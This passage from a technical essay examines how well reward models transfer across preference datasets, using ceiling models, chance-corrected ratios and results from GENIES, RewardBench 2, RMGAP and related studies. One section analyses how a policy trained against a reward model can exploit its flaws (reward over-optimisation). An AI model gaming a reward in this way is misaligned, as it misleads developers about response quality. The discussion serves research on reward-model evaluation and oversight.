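If a ceiling looks too low, the developer can add source data to the ceiling model's training set. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025), which studies transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, reports one ceiling trained on target preferences alone and another trained on source and target preferences together, with four examples of each in every batch. The developer could also tune on source data first and then on target data. Mixed training often lowers accuracy, but this doesn't lower the ceiling if the developer keeps the target-only model too and uses whichever does better.

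The candidates should also include students and models tuned on other datasets. The developer should choose among them on the selection set, as with any other ceiling model. Including the source-tuned models restores the guarantee that none of them beats T on the selection pairs, although one may still beat T slightly on the test pairs by chance.

When a source-tuned model scores highest on the target domain, its score can serve as the ceiling for the other models but not for itself. If the Llama model tuned on RAIL sets the PKU-SafeRLHF ceiling at 96.48%, the model tuned on Anthropic Harmless, which scores 92.64%, has a gap of 3.84 points instead of −3.36. The RAIL model's own gap is zero by construction, so it isn't evidence of complete transfer. To measure how well the RAIL model transferred, the developer needs another candidate for the ceiling, such as the same model after additional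 tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF.

### Reporting a range

When two reasonable ceilings differ, the developer should report the transfer score under both. For the Qwen model tuned on UltraFeedback, the chance-corrected ratio is 0.61 with the original ceiling and 0.55 with the ANCHOR student's score as the ceiling. If the base model could score even higher, the true ratio is below 0.55.

The developer can also put a lower limit on the ratio. No ceiling can exceed 100%, so the ratio must be at least 12.99 / 50 = 0.26. If relabelling suggested that even a perfect judge would match only 85% of the test labels, the lower limit would rise to 12.99 / 35 = 0.37. The developer could then report that transfer was between 0.37 and 0.55 of what was possible, before allowing for sampling error. This range is wide, but reporting only 0.61 would hide the uncertainty about the best possible score.

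A low ceiling alone does not prove that the base model lacks knowledge. Qwen scored 88.05% on PKU-SafeRLHF when tuned on that dataset but 95.34% when tuned on RAIL, so the ceiling understated what the base model could do. The case for missing knowledge is much stronger if scores level off at about the same point with more target data, different tuning methods, probes at several layers and models tuned on other datasets. A larger base model trained on the same target pairs should also score clearly higher, because otherwise the labels could be limiting every model.

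## What reward-model studies have found with ceilings

In GENIES, the 2023 study by Clymer and colleagues, missing knowledge explained little of the poor transfer. LLaMA-30B scored close to 100% on most of the 69 shifts after tuning on target data, but averaged 66% after tuning on source data alone. Some of the ceilings may be too high because tuning on target data can teach the task itself, as with the ranking puzzles, but that could hardly explain such a large and widespread gap.

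The researchers also found that transfer accuracy had a correlation below 0.07 with the ceiling and 0.7 with the zero-shot baseline. The first figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ceilings barely vary and so could not have correlated strongly with anything. The height of the ceilings is better evidence. If the ceiling T is 97% and transfer accuracy S is 50%, missing knowledge explains at most 3 of the 50 points by which the model falls short of 100%.

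### Large shifts and diagnostic shifts

Transfer was usually good when the target was merely very different from the source, with LoRA reaching about 85% of its ceiling on average. On the diagnostic shifts, it reached about 53%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

The best-known example of good transfer is from Python programming to US history. Clymer and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% in their introduction, an elicitation ratio of 87% in their results section, and an accuracy of 90% in an appendix note. The 84% accuracy matches the 87% ratio if the ceiling is about 97%, but an accuracy of 90% would make the ratio 93%. The published scores for random guessing imply that the untuned model gets about 66% of the history pairs right, so training on code added 18 or 24 points, depending on which accuracy is correct.

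Models that transferred well to distant subjects still failed when the instructions asked for something unusual. LLaMA-30B tuned on US history scored 12.4% on *unhelpful_alpaca*, where the instructions apparently call for unhelpful answers. The ceiling was 100% and the untuned model scored 13.8%, so the tuning had barely changed its preference for helpful answers.

Across all the targets, the source-tuned model agreed with the untuned model's choices on 70% of pairs and with the correct labels on only 66%. This is odd, because a reward model starts with a random head that has no built-in preference for likely text. Clymer and colleagues consider three explanations:

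- The untuned model may do well on the targets that the base model understands best. The ceilings count against this, since they are high almost everywhere.
- The tuned model may have learned to prefer text that a language model finds predictable. That rule would have been right on 78% of the source pairs in the large shifts and 67% in the diagnostic ones. But the rule's accuracy on a source only weakly predicted how far the two models made the same mistakes on the target (a correlation of 0.2). When the researchers trained on sources where the rule was usually wrong, the correlation between Z and S disappeared, whereas a learned preference for unpredictable text should have made it negative.
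- Tuning may more easily pick up features that are common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona. The researchers think this is possible but call their evidence weak.

Whatever the cause, Z is a useful warning because it needs no training, and a low value on a new target suggests that a reward model tuned on ordinary data will probably do badly there too.

### The fifteen hardest shifts

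Clymer and colleagues built a benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly. A method that matched every ceiling would have an average differential elicitation of 48%. Mass Mean Shift, the difference-of-means probe, scored highest at 12%, and LoRA scored 4%. By the plain elicitation ratio, the untuned model reached 52% of its ceilings, LoRA 56% and Mass Mean Shift 64%.

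These averages don't quite match the scores the study lists for each shift. The table compares the published averages with averages recalculated from those scores, both with and without the shift from short to long preferred responses.

| Method | Published average | Recalculated, all 15 shifts | Recalculated, without the length shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography (better prompt) | 9% | 10% | 7% |
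| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic | 9% | 10% | 7% |
| LoRA | 4% | 8% | 9% |
| Contrast Consistent Search | 4% | 7% | 3% |
| Random guessing | −1% | 2% | −2% |

Nearly two thirds of Mass Mean Shift's lead over LoRA comes from the length shift, where LoRA failed almost completely. Without that shift, LoRA moves from fourth place to second. The benchmark therefore gives better evidence that all the methods fall far short of their ceilings than it does about which method transfers best. Mass Mean Shift itself did about as well as guessing, or worse, on six of the 15 shifts.

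### Larger models

A larger base model helped only on the shifts that were large but not diagnostic. On these shifts, T, S and Z all rose from OpenLLaMA-3B to LLaMA-30B, and S rose faster than Z. On the diagnostic shifts, transfer did not improve on average. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with their untuned versions.

Results on small models predicted results on large ones fairly well. Across the 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B's transfer accuracy with LoRA correlated at 0.95 with that of LLaMA-13B, 0.90 with LLaMA-7B and 0.74 with OpenLLaMA-3B. A developer could therefore use a small model to find the shifts on which a larger one is likely to generalise poorly. But the largest of these models is only ten times the size of the smallest, and Clymer and colleagues do not claim that the correlations hold over a wider range of sizes.

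### Transfer between preference datasets

Le and colleagues found much smaller gaps on ordinary preference data. Across their 24 transfers, the strong models trained on original source labels averaged 5.22 points below the target ceilings. Students trained on a weaker model's labels fell slightly further below the ceilings, and how much further depended on the training method. In one method, SEAM, the untuned strong model writes reasons for and against each response before the weaker model chooses a label.

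| Method | Gap on the student's own dataset | Gap on a new dataset | Part due to weak labels | Part due to the change of dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | 1.01 points | 6.37 points | 1.15 points | 82% |
| Confidence-based | 1.56 points | 6.27 points | 1.05 points | 83% |
| SEAM | 8.73 points | 8.05 points | 2.83 points | 65% |
| ANCHOR | −0.11 points | 5.45 points | 0.23 points | 96% |

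A naively trained student scored only a point below its ceiling on its own dataset but more than six points below on a new one, so testing it only on familiar data would have missed most of the problem. The table also shows that little is left to gain, at least on average, from better ways of training on weak source labels, because ANCHOR had already removed nearly all of the loss from training on them.

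The gap averages 5.22 points overall, but 8.4 for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness datasets. The harmlessness gap is smaller mainly because of the four transfers to PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on other datasets beat the ceiling. Without those transfers, it averages 5.9 points.

Models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF also generalised poorly, falling 9.1 points short of the ceilings on the other two harmlessness datasets. Between Anthropic Harmless and RAIL, a much smaller dataset, the gap averaged only 2.7 points in each direction. This strengthens the suspicion of a problem with the PKU-SafeRLHF training pairs or with how the models fitted them.

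On the chance-corrected scale, the models trained on original source labels reached 83% of the ceiling, while LLaMA-30B in GENIES reached about a third. The difference is partly due to the choice of shifts, since GENIES includes many diagnostic ones.

The 5.22 points also have no single cause, because several properties of the data change together between datasets. A better tuning method might recover the part caused by relying on features that work only in the source, but not the part caused by differences in the annotators' taste. The experiments can't show how large each part is. Le and colleagues don't claim that drift in the model's activations is the only cause. In one case, the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 stayed below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful at every strength of the ANCHOR penalty they tried.

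### Benchmarks without a ceiling

The main reward-model benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 rank models by score and compare the scores with random guessing. The main results of *RewardBench 2* and *RMGAP* include no model trained on the benchmark's own kind of data, so a low score could come from poor transfer, missing knowledge or unclear labels.

The format of the test can also lower a score. Leading models score at least 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* than on the original RewardBench. The original had models choose between two responses, but the new version mostly has them choose the best of four, which lowers the score for random guessing from 50% to 25%. A model that is right on 90% of pairs might answer 80% of the questions reliably and pick at random on the rest, in which case it would choose the best of four 85% of the time. If instead its comparisons with the three worse responses are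 independent, it would get all three right 73% of the time (0.9³). The format alone could then account for 5 to 17 points of the drop.

*RMGAP* tested reward models on the same responses in two formats, choosing between a pair and picking the best of four. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B had the highest pair accuracy, at 69.97%, but scored 49.16% on best-of-four.

Even on pairs, about 70% is a low score. In *RMGAP*, Qwen3-235B, which is about thirty times larger than the Skywork model, scored almost the same (69.77%) when asked to rank all four responses. Its rankings stayed the same across three wordings of a prompt in only 16% of cases, against 58% for the Skywork model. *RMGAP* concludes that a lack of capacity can't fully explain the low scores, and that the method of extracting a score also matters.

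The labels may also limit scores. The best dedicated reward model scored 73% on chat and 66% on reasoning. *RMGAP* suggests that solutions to maths and coding problems leave less room for differences in style, which makes the four responses harder to tell apart. If so, the ceiling is lower for reasoning, and the 7-point difference may have nothing to do with transfer.

Adding a ceiling would take little work. Each of the 1,097 items has four responses and 12 prompts, which gives 36 comparisons per item and 39,492 in total. A developer could tune the Skywork model's base model on 200 items and test it on the rest. If the tuned model scored 73%, the Skywork model would already be close to the limit, but if it scored 95%, most of the Skywork model's errors would be failures of transfer.

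*RewardBench 2* reports experiments that vary the base model and the training data separately, and these partly substitute for a ceiling. In maths, the base model mattered most. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B beat models ten times larger built on Llama and Tulu, whichever preference dataset they had trained on. This suggests that the weaker models lacked mathematical ability that preference training could not supply. For other skills, the data made a difference. One dataset helped with safety and spotting off-topic answers, and another with factual accuracy, so at least some of the errors in those skills came from tuning.

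A comparison with the untuned model also doesn't show how much of the possible improvement a reward model has achieved. *RM-OPD* (2026) trains separate reward models for three domains, combines them into one and tests it on other kinds of task. On one set of chat questions, the combined model scored 60.98%, against 59.43% for the base model. This gain of 1.55 points would be 60% of the possible improvement if the ceiling were 62%, but 5% if it were 90%.

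Older results have the same ambiguity. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) found that unfamiliar responses lowered accuracy more than unfamiliar prompts did. They conclude that reward models are more sensitive to changes in responses, but the unfamiliar responses may have been harder to rank. A separate ceiling for each shift would help show which explanation is right.

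### Recent studies with a reference score

Some recent work includes a reference of this kind. The study of transfer from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, covered in the discussion of low ceilings, trained reward models on preferences in the target languages. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does something similar for Precog-RM, a reward model that predicts whether an AI agent's attempt at a task will succeed. The paper measures the chance that the model scores a successful attempt higher than a failed one, and guessing would give 0.5.

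When the training data included attempts by the same agent model as the test, the score was about 0.86. With attempts by one other agent model, it averaged 0.795, and with two others it rose to 0.835. Corrected for chance, these two scores are 82% and 93% of the same-agent score. The tasks stayed the same, so the improvement came from training on a wider range of agents.

On benchmarks absent from its training data, the model did no better than its untrained version, and sometimes worse, no matter how many other benchmarks it had trained on. But a single model trained on all the benchmarks matched models trained on each one separately. The same architecture could evidently handle these benchmarks after training on them, so the poor results reflect a failure to transfer, unless that training taught the model something new.

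*MemReward* (2026) uses language models trained on correct rewards as a ceiling for models trained on predicted rewards. On three kinds of task that the reward predictor had not trained on, the average difference was 0.23 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.75 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. This difference measures how useful the predicted rewards are for training. It does not show how many responses the predictor judged correctly, because a language model may learn well from rewards that are often slightly wrong.

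### What a ceiling of 100% leaves open

Clymer and colleagues wanted reward models to judge how well a response follows its instruction. They acknowledge that high ceilings can't show whether the base model has a general concept of following instructions, because each ceiling comes from a separate model trained on one narrow target.

For example, a ceiling model for the science questions in *arc* can do well by preferring true answers, and one for the reversed version, *wrong_arc*, by preferring false ones, without using the instruction in either case. Both could score close to 100% even if the base model had not learned that the instruction determines which answer is right.

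Tuning the ceiling model on diverse instructions, as they suggest, would test this better. If the set mixed ordinary questions with requests for wrong answers, a model that always preferred true answers, or always preferred false ones, would fail on some pairs. To do well on both kinds of request, a model would have to use the instruction.

For the proposal to work, the set has to contain enough of these conflicts. Otherwise a model could score well by preferring helpful, predictable text, as the reward models in the study seem to have done. Including even a few examples from the target may also reveal a cue, but leaving the target out makes the new score another transfer score from a broader source, which a source-tuned model could beat.

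### Average accuracy and optimised policies

S and T are both averages over a fixed set of pairs. Training a language model against the reward model changes the responses, and the language model may end up producing the ones that the reward model gets most wrong. Clymer and colleagues therefore point out that a reward model used this way has to generalise well in the worst case.

Average accuracy can hide a reward model's flaws. Suppose 1% of a language model's responses contain a phrase that the reward model wrongly scores above everything else. About 2% of random pairs include such a response, so the flaw lowers accuracy by at most 2 points. But if the developer generates 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping one with the phrase is 15%. With 100 responses, it is 63%. Reinforcement learning can raise the chance further by making the phrase more common.

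A ceiling model may have the same kinds of flaws. If S and T are both 95%, the source-tuned model matches the ceiling on average, but either model could be easy to exploit, and the two may fail on different responses.

Some evidence shows that accuracy does predict performance when the selection is mild. *RewardBench 2* used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. Le and colleagues ran a smaller test, in which their Llama students picked the best of four responses on UltraFeedback:

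| Student's training data (with ANCHOR) | Pair accuracy | Picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.4% | 55.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 72.1% | 48.9% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 70.7% | 45.2% |

The chance-corrected ratio for HelpSteer3 is 0.81 on pairs and 0.78 on sets of four, with the student trained on UltraFeedback as the reference. For Anthropic Helpful, it falls from 0.75 on pairs to 0.66 on sets of four. Pair accuracy ranked the students correctly but somewhat overstated how well they transferred in practice.

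Accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. *RewardBench 2* also used 17 reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models, as long as they came from the same model family as the language model and had trained on similar prompts. Without that match, even reward models with top scores often gave poor results. A developer could therefore close a large gap between S and T and see no benefit after PPO, or choose the base model with the highest ceiling and end up with a worse language model.

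*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also found that, among the best reward models of the time, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) treats recurring over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the responses get worse, as a sign that reward models generalise rather poorly outside their training data. A fairer test of transfer would score S and T on responses from a language model that has been trained against the source-tuned reward model. This would require new labels, but it would cover the responses where a flaw would do the most damage.

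### Targets that nobody can label

Developers most need to know how well reward models transfer to domains where people can't judge the responses, such as proposals for advancing AI safety research. Those domains have no labels, so developers can't train a ceiling model or measure S there.

Clymer and colleagues argue that developers can study shifts that resemble the one they care about but have labels in both the source and target domains, much as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before anyone flies with them. Some of the shifts in GENIES go from easy questions to hard ones, with difficulty defined by how many English speakers could judge the answers. Others go from poor responses to good ones. If a tuning method comes close to the ceiling on many such shifts, it is more likely to work on the one nobody can check.

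The study restricts tuning methods to keep its tests analogous to real conditions. A method may access only one target example at a time, so it can't cluster the target pairs. Clustering might work well on data that pair clearly good responses with clearly bad ones, but real data are less clear-cut. The rules also restrict generating extra training data, because added examples could remove the difficulty that a shift was meant to include.

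The analogy is weakest for questions beyond human ability, where it matters most. As Clymer and colleagues acknowledge, a language model can do well on every task in the study by imitating human judgement. A model that imitates people and one that judges correctly would give different answers to questions beyond human ability, but testing on these shifts cannot distinguish them. The researchers suggest studying tasks at which language models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The text contains the right answer, so a developer could train a ceiling model even though people do the task badly.

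The estimate also depends on the choice of analogies. Based on the large shifts alone, a reward model would be expected to reach about 85% of its ceiling on the unlabelled target, compared with 53% based on the diagnostic shifts alone. The data don't show which group the real target resembles. The results also measure the share of the base model's ability that transfers, not how much ability it has on the target. A method could draw out everything a model knows about safety research, and the model would still be a poor judge if it knew very little.

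Le and colleagues can measure a ceiling because they use a small teacher model in place of human supervisors and still have the original labels. The comparison with human supervision holds only to the extent that the mistakes of a model with one or two billion parameters resemble those of people judging work they don't understand.

A developer can also use unlabelled target pairs to find a minimum error rate. Suppose two reward models, one tuned on a narrow source and one on a diverse set of instructions, disagree on 30% of the pairs. At least one model is wrong on each of those pairs, so their error rates add up to at least 30%, and at least one model has an error rate of 15% or more. Agreement is less informative, because both models may have learned the same human misconception.
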